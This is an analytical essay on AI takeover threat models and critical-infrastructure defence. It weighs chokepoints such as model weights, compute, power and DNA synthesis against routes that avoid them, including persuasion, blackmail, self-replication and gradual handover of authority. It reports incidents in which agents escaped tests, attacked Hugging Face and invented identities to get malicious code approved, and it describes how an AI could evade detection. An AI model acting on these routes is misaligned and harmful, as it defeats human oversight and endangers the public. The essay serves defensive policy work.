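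Outsiders mostly have to infer a developer's security level from what it says it defends against. The security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 aims to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, which puts it at about level 3 at best. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the research needed to build data centres that resist the most sophisticated attacks is still underdeveloped.

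The levels also describe human attackers. A model that writes its developer's code starts inside the company with legitimate access, so a high level against foreign spies doesn't guarantee protection against the model. Some measures, such as limiting the rate of outgoing traffic, help against both. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them out would take 23 days at one megabyte a second, compared with under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit its traffic in this way. The limit is useful only if someone notices the transfer during those 23 days and the AI cannot change the setting.

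Containment has already failed. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, notes that frontier models have escaped test environments and hacked live systems on the internet. In the worst case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, so the incident is evidence of weak containment rather than of a bid for power.

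### Computing power

An AI cannot run without a computer, so it needs computing power at every stage. Whether defenders can withhold it depends on how much the AI needs.

Training a new frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and few companies can make or house them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so these shares are rough.

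Running a copy takes far less. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Companies around the world have bought millions of comparable chips. If a stolen copy needs one server, chip concentration hardly matters. Karnofsky's millions of copies would need thousands of data centre halls, which would be much harder to hide.

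*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states track to limit nuclear weapons. It proposes monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location checks into the chips. But chips, unlike uranium, can be used over the internet. ARI points out that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese state, used restricted Nvidia chips by renting them from Amazon's cloud. A government that knew where every chip was might still not know who was using it, so cloud companies would also have to check their customers and watch for unusually large workloads.

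### Money

An AI would probably need some money to rent computers, pay people and buy equipment, unless it stole everything it needed. It wouldn't need to control a bank. There are far too many sources of money to guard, since an AI could do paid work, trade, commit fraud or accept gifts from supporters.

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. If one advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, that sum would rent about 85,000 chips for a year. Thieves lose part of what they steal in laundering it, and a cloud company should question such a large new customer. Still, the theft shows how an attacker can exploit weak security in one industry to get a scarce resource from another.

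Banks already screen customers and payments for money laundering. This screening can expose an AI's human helpers or slow a very large purchase, but it won't stop a company with real revenue and a human director from paying its server bills.

### Electricity and communications

A data centre's operator can buy electricity without controlling the grid, and an AI in a rented data centre could do the same. Control of the electricity supply matters more to people than to the AI, because cutting the power is one way to stop an AI they can no longer stop through software.

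ARI identifies several chokepoints in the power and network infrastructure that AI data centres rely on. Large AI sites depend on specialised substations and large transformers that take months or years to replace, and most sites have only short-term backup power. Data centres are spread out, but much of their traffic passes through a few internet exchange points and "carrier hotels" (buildings where many networks connect). ARI also says that losing 0.1% of data packets can stall a training run, but its source is a blog about a certification exam.

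ARI treats these points as weaknesses because an enemy could use them to shut down American AI, but defenders could also use them against a misaligned AI. If a site gets all its power through one substation, it can be shut off from outside the building. On-site generators that keep the site running through a foreign attack would remove that option. Operators could fit the generators with a manual disconnect that no software can override, similar to the float switch on Idaho's storage tank.

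An off switch works only on a known site. If the AI has copies elsewhere, cutting power to one data centre does little more than reduce its capacity. About 3,000 utilities sell electricity in the United States alone, and none is likely to recognise which of its customers is hosting a copy. A national blackout would stop far more copies, but it would seriously harm people and miss any copies abroad.

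### Biological synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order could, in principle, supply part of what someone would need for a biological weapon. An AI could use such a weapon to kill or threaten people, but it has other ways to do both, so it doesn't need synthetic DNA to take over. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the AI would have to design, process, weaponise and deploy the pathogen as well as acquire the material, with help from people or capable robots.

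Screening means that suppliers check customers and compare orders with known sequences of concern. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, says they hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The remaining 20% still matters, because a buyer needs only one supplier willing to fill an order without screening it.

Public rules on screening DNA orders are patchy. The American framework of 2024 applied to research with federal funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Screening elsewhere is largely voluntary. It also has known gaps, since some suppliers don't take part, some laboratories can make DNA themselves, and software that looks for known dangers is less effective against new ones. Universal screening would be cheap compared with most measures in this list and would also help against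 human attackers. It would close the biological routes to power that depend on commercial suppliers, but it wouldn't affect any other route.

### Armed force, nuclear command and robots

In the last stage, an AI would need armed force or some other way to stop people from taking power back. Armed force could come from sources such as national armies, private companies and civilian machines that an intruder turns into weapons.

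Nuclear weapons are the most concentrated of these. Nine countries have them, and the United States and Russia hold nearly 90% of the warheads. RAND's study covers three ways AI might lead to their use. A government could build AI into its process for deciding on their use, an AI could deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the launch systems. Securing those systems addresses the third but not the second, because deceived leaders would be authorised to give the order.

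Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check that the other complies. Nuclear weapons are a poor tool for an AI that still needs data centres and people to maintain them, so threatening to use the weapons would help it more than using them.

Militaries are moving faster with other uses of AI. ARI reports that the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a permanent programme in 2026 and plans to integrate it across command and control. It also reports that American forces have used AI for real-time targeting in Iran. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". When an AI recommends targets, officers still command the forces that strike them, but under time pressure they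 may check its recommendations less and less.

An AI could use civilian robots, vehicles and drones as a source of physical force without controlling an army. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They are most worried about machines that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to act alone. Robot vacuum cleaners have none of these, so counting all robots greatly overstates the danger. For machines that do have them, the manufacturer's update server may be a chokepoint through which an attacker could hijack the whole fleet, much as attackers used M.E.Doc's update server to spread NotPetya.

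The paper favours robots designed for one task, mandatory security levels and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities, though it notes that most of these restrictions would have an economic cost. In a related RAND exercise, officials and experts responded to an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants prioritised fast analysis of the AI and its cyber activity, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A list of protected assets does not provide the analysis or the response plan.

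### Comparison with the 55 National Critical Functions

Of the 55 US National Critical Functions, 18 closely match something on the takeover-based list. Nine of these concern communications, six concern finance and three concern electricity. The matches below are based only on the functions' names, so sub-functions may cover some needs that appear unmatched.

| What an AI might need | Closest national functions | Match | What an AI could do while the function works normally |
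|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generating, transmitting and distributing it | Covered | Buy it like any customer |
| Communications | All nine in the connections group | Covered | Coordinate copies and helpers |
| Money | Six, including banking and payments | Covered | Pay through a company with human directors |
| Computing power | Information technology products and services | Partly covered | Rent servers |
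| Model weights | Protecting sensitive information | Partly covered | Copy the file and leave the original in place |
| Biological synthesis | Research and development, chemical production | Partly covered | Place an order that passes screening |
| Conventional military force | Materiel and operational support to defence | Partly covered | Shape what commanders see |
| Nuclear command | None by name | Absent | Deceive the people with authority to launch |
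| Civilian robots | None by name | Absent | Send a fleet new instructions |
| Developers' training and approval systems | None by name | Absent | Influence the next model |

CISA's definition of a critical function covers corruption as well as disruption, but it misses much of the problem. As the last column shows, in most rows an AI gets what it needs from a function that is working as its operators intend. A bank that processes every payment on time has not failed, even if one customer is a front for an AI. So even in the covered rows, there is less protection than there appears to be. The AI doesn't need to control electricity, which is the best match on the list.

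The largest gap is in the last row, which covers the developer's internal systems. These are the strongest candidate for a chokepoint, yet few people outside the company would notice if the systems went down for a week.

### The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

In its August 2026 report, ARI asks the president to designate AI as a 17th critical infrastructure sector, which would fill part of that gap. The sector would include model development and weights, data centres, AI chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

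ARI bases its case on the four tests that CISA proposed in 2021 for a new sector:

1. The sector's parts provide a common function. ARI says that they all exist to build or run AI.
2. Disrupting it would be debilitating. Many agencies and companies depend on a few models, so one compromised model could affect everything built on it.
3. Existing rules don't manage its risks. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this point, finding no separate federal effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres.
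4. Coordination would help. Companies have reasons to protect their own secrets, but their efforts stop at the edge of the firm.

Designation would give the sector a lead agency and, once the rule is final, bring AI companies under the incident reporting law. Officials would name the most important companies as Systemically Important Entities. ARI also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable security standards.

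The objections are mostly practical. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, but perhaps as part of an existing sector such as information technology. He said advocates for space and cloud computing have made similar requests, and predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to designate space as its own sector, partly because it was already part of many others. That reasoning could apply even more strongly to AI. ARI replies that agencies already regulated space systems, whereas nobody has comparable authority over AI.

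ARI's co-author Jessica Maksimov favours CISA as the lead agency because it already works across sectors. But CISA is short of staff, and the earlier lists show that designation without staff or legal duties achieves little. The proposal would be stronger if enforceable standards came before designation.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a narrower proposal to designate only AI data centres. This would avoid arguments about what counts as AI, but it would leave out the developers' decisions about training and release. The group also wants more data centres for redundancy. The spare capacity would keep hospitals' AI tools running after an attack, but it would also give a misaligned AI more places to run.

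ARI covers stolen weights and models that appear to work while carrying malicious code, as well as outages, but the attackers it describes are foreign states and criminals. To help against a misaligned AI, the standards would have to treat the developer's own models as possible intruders, limiting what they can change and keeping logs they cannot alter. Incident reports would also have to cover a model that escapes its test environment, even if it causes no damage.

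### Deterrence, chips and secrets

Hendrycks and colleagues start from rivalry between states. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* has three priorities:

- **Deterrence.** States threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks dominance through AI, or that might lose control of it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
- **Nonproliferation.** States keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and companies build safeguards against misuse.
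- **Competitiveness.** States adopt AI in their economies and armed forces, and make chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot cut off the supply.

The first two priorities focus on chips, weights and data centres, which also rank high on the takeover-based list. Deterrence gives a state a reason to hold back before it builds a dangerous system, which no asset list does. The paper argues that a form of this deterrence already exists because sabotage is fairly easy, with options from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

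If that is right, the strategy conflicts with ARI's. Deterrence by sabotage requires data centres that rivals can damage, but ARI wants to harden them against those rivals. A government that pursued both strategies thoroughly would weaken the threat of sabotage that was supposed to restrain everyone. The third priority also works against the others because it puts AI into more military systems, although the paper calls for care in command and control.

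Deterrence acts on governments rather than on a misaligned AI. The threat of sabotage may persuade a state to slow down, but only if rivals can tell in time that its project is dangerous. An AI that hides its aims from its developer would also hide them from foreign intelligence. A strike on a data centre also wouldn't affect any weights already copied elsewhere.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against relying on sabotage at all. It compares several futures, including one in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow AI development, and concludes that only an international "Off Switch and Halt" keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptable. That conclusion depends on the researchers' view that AI development will probably lead to extinction by default. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller could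 share their doubts about sabotage and still reject a halt. The off switch they want from governments would depend on the same concentration of chips and data centres, so it too gets harder to build as hardware spreads.

### Which candidates are true chokepoints

| Candidate | Stage where it matters most | Could an AI do without it? | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's systems and weights | Avoiding correction | Not if its weights are secret | Yes, until a copy gets out |
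| Large-scale computing | Gathering resources | Only if it needs few copies and no new model | Partly |
| A single server | All | No | No, there are too many |
| Money | Gathering resources | Probably not | No, there are too many sources |
| Electricity and communications | All | No, but it needs only supply | Only for shutting down a known site |
| Biological synthesis | Keeping power | Yes | Only for some biological routes |
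| Nuclear command | Keeping power | Yes | Only for unauthorised launch |
| Other armed force | Keeping power | It needs some means of defeating resistance | No, there are too many sources |

Only the first row comes close to meeting both conditions, and it covers the period when the model is still inside the company. The AI has more substitutes at each later stage, so defenders get the most from money spent during this one. Large-scale computing is the best second line of defense, because an AI whose plan needs millions of copies has to run them in buildings that people can find.

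The first chokepoint is also a separate chokepoint at each developer. If five companies each have a 95% chance of keeping control of their models for a year, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five succeed is 0.77. With ten companies, it is 0.60. The protection is also temporary if open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months, because anyone will be able to download a model capable of a takeover some months after a secret model first becomes capable of one.

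## Checking for routes to power that avoid the protected systems

On the takeover-based list, only the developer's own systems come close to being a true chokepoint. Several other candidates, such as large-scale computing, are weaker. To audit the list, analysts can write out each route by which an AI might gain lasting power, mark the first step that touches a protected system, and then decide whether anyone would stop the AI there. For example, an AI that a utility has installed in its control room touches a protected system every day with the staff's approval, so that contact alone would not lead them to stop it.

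Nobody has documented an AI attempting a takeover, so the evidence for most routes comes from tests, incidents with other causes, and argument. An audit can show that a route avoids the protected systems, but it gives little idea of how likely the route is to work.

### Authority that people hand over

An AI could gain authority over important systems without breaking into anything. Suppose a water utility has an AI recommend when to run its pumps. The recommendations are good, so managers let the AI run the pumps itself. Operators who could do the job by hand retire, and the utility doesn't replace them. After a few years, removing the AI would disrupt the water supply, so managers tolerate behaviour from it that they would once have rejected.

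Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing group Apollo Research, identify three things that people decide when they put an AI to work:

- its deployment context, meaning the task and the setting
- its affordances, meaning the means it has of affecting the world, such as a connection to the pump controllers
- its permissions, meaning what it may do with those means without asking

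Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen all three until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access for people to lose control of them once something goes wrong, whether through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A capable AI might also talk its users into granting it more permissions. The argument is theoretical, and they put no probability on it.

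Some evidence suggests that the handover has begun. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 published tools that connect AI agents to financial software. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. AISI counted public listings without checking the publishers' claims, so the figures measure what was on offer rather than what banks had adopted.

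AI companies are also handing part of their own research to AI agents. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, agents write code and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Inc. Russia reports on a letter that the institute's leaders sent the British prime minister the same day. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher directs agent work equal to nearly six eight-hour days. A researcher who only checked that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

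Many of these figures are the companies' own estimates. But if agents produce more than people can check, companies will have to use other AIs to check the work, and according to the letter, mistakes those AIs miss could affect the next generation of models. This route goes through the developer's systems, which the AI is authorised to use.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a broader version in which no AI needs to be hostile. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI supplies more of these needs, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want, and people gradually lose influence without any sudden leap in technology. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one path, in which AI displaces so many workers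 that people cannot afford basic necessities. The AIs in these accounts don't need to act together, so this isn't a takeover in the usual sense, but people could still end up unable to take power back.

One reply, *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The accounts depend heavily on this assumption. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to restrict AI, which would slow the process. The reply is less reassuring if the losses come slowly, because voters may have little influence left by the time most of them want to use it. Either way, a list of protected systems doesn't help, since no system fails and nobody breaks in.

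### Persuading, paying and threatening people

An AI that cannot access a protected system itself could persuade, bribe or threaten someone with legitimate access into acting on its behalf.

The best evidence on argument comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a British study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders earned bonuses for success, and the debaters chose the policies themselves.

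| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, in a second experiment | About 8 more hours, coached with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

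The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved them by about 13. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the study's last experiment, which also measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

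Speed and volume seem to explain the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI posing as a colleague would have to write at a similar speed and length, so it would lose much of this advantage. But it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

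Changing someone's view of a policy is also much easier than getting an engineer to break the rules at work, because the engineer could lose their job and has colleagues to consult. The willingness of staff to report an approach matters as much as their resistance to persuasion. Suppose an AI approaches a data centre's staff one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 10% chance of reporting it. If one report ends the campaign, the AI finds a helper first only about 9% of the time, even with an unlimited number of people to approach. If the chance of each person reporting it is just 1%, the AI succeeds 50% of the time.

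Paying people avoids some of this difficulty, because a contractor hired for a legal job need not know who the employer is. In AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in April 2025, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at identity checks like those banks use, though AISI expected better image generation to help. A human helper can also pass these checks for them.

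Threats need less cooperation than either. An AI could blackmail an official with stolen messages, or gain control of something dangerous and threaten to use it unless people obey. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which an AI escapes its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon once and threatens to do so again. They argue that if success in one domain is enough for a takeover, strong defences in all the others won't prevent it.

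Their sequence does pass through a protected point, the weapon, so good security there would stop it. Blackmailing an official doesn't pass through any protected point until the official acts, and the official then uses valid credentials. Public threats, unlike private ones, reveal the AI while people may still be able to switch it off.

### Minor machines, other countries and unlisted suppliers

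To spread outside its developer's systems, an AI has to get hold of its weights, obtain money or computers, install copies of itself and keep people from removing them. AISI tested these four abilities separately with 20 families of tasks. The best model in April 2025 had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families.

The later results in AISI's trends report cover 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI said success outside the laboratory was unlikely because the tests were simplified and a real AI would have to complete all the steps undetected.

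In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research reports that three open-weight models each broke into a vulnerable test server and installed a working copy of themselves. The copies then did the same to other servers. Palisade concludes that an agent spreading this way "cannot be contained at a single point", because defenders have to disable every copy. Suppose defenders remove 99.5% of 1,000 running copies. If the remaining five double every week, there will be 1,000 again in about eight weeks.

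The smallest of the three models has 27 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 27 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most office laptops have, but a good workstation can hold it. A model with a trillion parameters needs a large server. So the models that can run hidden on minor machines today are much weaker than the leading ones, though small models become more capable each year.

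A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try. AISI had no evidence of models replicating spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 AI agents in realistic working scenarios without directly telling them to replicate, and found that the risk of self-replication was widespread but depended heavily on context. The two findings are compatible, because a scenario can give a model a reason to copy itself that an ordinary test doesn't. They suggest that the absence of attempts so far isn't a reliable safeguard.

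Copies can also run openly in a country that has no list, or rent servers from a supplier that isn't on any list. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect some permissive countries to remain even if others require safeguards. They also report that the ability to build models spreads quickly. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

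A national police force has no authority over servers abroad, and otto.barten and Martin note that a defending country's police could not act at all against an AI that took power without entering the country's territory. But surviving abroad would not by itself give the AI power over that country. For that, it would need trade, helpers, threats or force there, and most of these routes involve something that people could protect.

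### Many small attacks that add up

An attacker could also target only sites too minor to meet the thresholds for a national list. Suppose a region's repair crews can restore 20 of these sites a week, and an AI disables 25 a week. After 12 weeks, 60 sites are out of service. Repeated failures also use up spare parts, money and public trust, so a further shock does far more damage than it would have at the start.

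In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become routine even without an attacker. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with little slack will inevitably have accidents nobody can foresee. Many incidents, each far smaller than a national catastrophe, could together cost more than AI is worth. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

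He is concerned about cost rather than takeover, but frequent accidents would also make a deliberate campaign easier to hide. Disorder alone would not give an AI power, and people might respond by disconnecting AI systems, which would leave it worse off. The AI would gain power only if people turned to it for help, for instance by giving it emergency control of the grid because human operators could no longer keep up. This route would then join the first one, because people would be giving the AI access to the protected system.

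### A human faction with AI help

A small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research group Forethought, argues that coups have always needed many people's cooperation and that AI could replace much of it. It identifies three dangers: AI workers loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into widely used systems, and exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy, weapons or hacking.

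Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing it. The order has about an 11% chance of getting through. If obedient AI replaces eight of the officials, that chance rises to 64%.

Making AI obey its owner doesn't solve this problem, because the owner may be the one seeking power. otto.barten and Martin expect some owners to want their AI to take over because they think it would govern better or fear that a rival's AI would take over first. Police can act only once someone breaks the law, and a faction that already governs may be able to change the law.

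The faction may also already have lawful control of the protected systems. Security around nuclear command keeps outsiders away from the weapons but doesn't stop a commander who joins the plot, and a developer's leaders already control its models. For now, such a faction would still have difficulty using physical force, because armies consist mostly of people who can refuse orders. A misaligned AI could also gain power this way, by helping a faction win and then making itself too useful to remove.

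### What AI agents reached in 2026

Several AI agents acted against real organisations during tests in 2026 while working on tasks that testers had set them. None of these incidents was a takeover attempt, and nothing published suggests that the agents were seeking lasting power.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian-language report that cites Reuters, attributes 17 of the actions to an Anthropic agent and two to an OpenAI agent. AISI found no actual harm. In the most serious case, a small-scale example of the persuasion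 route, an Anthropic agent invented online identities to try to get a person to approve malicious code.

AISI had allowed its agents to use the internet, so they hadn't escaped, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. The Insider also reports that Anthropic acknowledged its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests.

Probably no critical infrastructure list would have directed attention to Hugging Face, because AI isn't a designated sector in the United States. Defenders could not have used a ranking based on the harm an outage would cause to predict the agents' apparent interest in how a test would score them. The Insider doesn't name the other organisations, so readers cannot check them against a list.

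### Whether all routes lead back to the list

People who favour protecting only a short list of systems have a good answer to this concern. To hold power for long, an AI needs computers, electricity and some way to defeat resistance. People can outlast an AI that has many followers but no data centre. Any route that starts at an unprotected system would therefore have to pass through a protected one eventually, and defenders could stop the AI there without having identified every route in advance.

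For now, an AI needs people to repair power lines and build chips, and those people can stop doing it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, says that when AI could become self-sufficient depends on humanoid robots. But even while AI depends on people, defending only the chokepoints works only if defenders can detect the AI's arrival early enough and are willing to resist.

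Many crossings would look ordinary, such as a front company renting servers or managers granting an AI one more permission. The clearest sign would be a sudden demand for a lot of computing power, but an AI could avoid creating one by growing slowly.

Checking in time is even harder. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July and says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI took a week even though the agents weren't trying to hide a bid for power. Governments learn even later. The letter from AISI's leaders, as Inc. Russia describes it, says companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

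A failed early attempt to take power could provide a warning. otto.barten and Martin think some misaligned AIs might act before they were strong enough to succeed, for example because they expected their developers to replace them soon. A more patient AI, or one with better prospects, would not give this warning.

Even a visible crossing may meet little resistance. By then, hospitals and banks might depend on the AI, and some of the people with authority over the off switch might owe their positions to it. Organisations have the same difficulty removing people. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days.

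Some historical cases also support the view that capturing a few levers of power is enough. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and for months used his authority to command an empire of millions. In 1917, the Bolsheviks took Petrograd's telephone exchange, railway stations, bridges and state bank within about a day, and their rivals could not organise a response.

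Neither group could hold power with those levers alone. The Spaniards relied on large numbers of local allies and did not capture the last Inca stronghold until 1572. The Bolsheviks fought a civil war for about five years. Both cases support the convergence argument, since force eventually decided the outcome. But they also show the problem with relying on it, because the newcomers already had the treasury, the communications or the ruler by the time anyone tested their strength, and the defenders had to fight from a much weaker position. A modern list of systems to protect might include bridges and telephone exchanges, but it would leave out people's habit of obeying their emperor.

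### An audit with eight routes

Suppose an auditor finds eight independent routes to a takeover, with chances of success of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate real ones with any confidence. Suppose also that the five routes most likely to succeed cross protected systems, and that defenders close them completely.

If the AI makes a single attempt, it takes the best route left, and its chance falls from 30% to 10%. If it tries all the routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of the chances that each fails:

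Before: 1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.74

After: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.19

Closing five of the eight routes is clearly worth doing. It would leave the AI with a 19% chance of success overall, compared with 47% if defenders instead halved its chance on every route. But 19% is nearly twice the 10% that a defender would report after checking only the best remaining route, and it is far too high for an outcome that people could not reverse.

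| Assumption | All eight open | Five closed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes one attempt | 30% | 10% |
| It tries every route | 74% | 19% |
| It tries them in turn, and each failure has an even chance of getting it shut down | 43% | 13% |
| It tries every route, and the auditor has missed a ninth with a 15% chance | 78% | 31% |
| It tries every route, and people stop it at a late crossing 38% of the time | 46% | 12% |

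The third row shows the value of catching failed attempts, which helps against every route, including those nobody has listed. In the fourth row, the missed route raises the chance only slightly while the other eight are open, but it adds 12 points once defenders have closed five of them. Searching for missing routes therefore becomes more valuable as the known ones close.

The last row tests the convergence argument. It assumes that people notice the late crossing 90% of the time, that 70% of those warnings come early enough, and that people successfully resist in 60% of the remaining cases. People would then stop the AI only 38% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6), even though each figure looks fairly encouraging alone. Raising all three to 90% would stop it 73% of the time. With all eight routes open, that would cut its overall chance of success to 20%, about as much as closing five routes would.

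Treating the routes as independent can overstate the AI's chance of success, because real routes share steps, such as escaping notice or raising money. If the weaker routes could succeed only when the strongest would have succeeded too, trying all eight would be no better than trying the strongest alone. But the calculation also holds the chance on each route fixed, and an AI that finds five routes closed can put more effort into the other three. If that doubled its chance on each, its overall chance would rise from 19% to 35%.

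### What the uncovered routes call for

No list will close all these routes, so defenders need measures that don't depend on one. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. Some prevent a harmful use of AI, others stop that use from causing initial harm, and the rest limit the damage that follows. Most of the measures below are in the first two groups.

| Route | Does it cross a protected point? | What it calls for |
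|---|---|---|
| Authority that people hand over | Yes, but with permission | Narrow permissions and practice at working without the AI |
| AI research done by AI | Yes, but with permission | Research no faster than people can check it |
| Gradual loss of influence | No | Laws on work, taxes, ownership and voting |
| Persuasion and payment | Yes, through someone with valid access | Approval by two people and easy reporting |
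| Threats | Only if they depend on a protected weapon or plant | Rules agreed in advance about who answers a demand |
| Copies on minor machines | Not until it needs large-scale computing | Baseline security and removal of copies across borders |
| Many small attacks | Not necessarily | Combined incident reports and spare repair capacity |
| Other countries and suppliers | Late, if at all | Agreements between governments and checks on foreign cloud customers |
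| Human faction | Yes, often with lawful control | Divided authority and inspection of models for hidden loyalties |

When people hand authority to an AI, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether it needs each affordance, then giving it only the permissions its task requires. A utility could also have staff run the pumps without the AI for one day a month. This drill would reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would help keep the AI removable and show the utility if it no longer was.

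AI research needs a similar limit, and outsiders need to be able to confirm that companies observe it. Developers now decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and outsiders often cannot verify what they do. The letter to the prime minister promised draft standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Because these standards would be voluntary, they will help least with the company most tempted to ignore them.

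Persuasion, payment and blackmail all rely on a person acting alone. If sensitive changes require a second person's approval, the AI has to win over two people. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that both people in a given pair agree is one in 10,000. A company should also promise not to punish staff who admit that someone has deceived or blackmailed them, because fear of punishment gives a blackmailer power over them.

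To spot a campaign of small attacks, someone has to add up incidents across companies and sectors, including those too minor to report under current rules. Jackson argues that the ability to absorb and recover from AI incidents is also a competitive advantage, which gives companies a reason to pay for some of that ability. They will probably still underinvest in repair crews that mostly help their neighbours, so governments may have to fund those.

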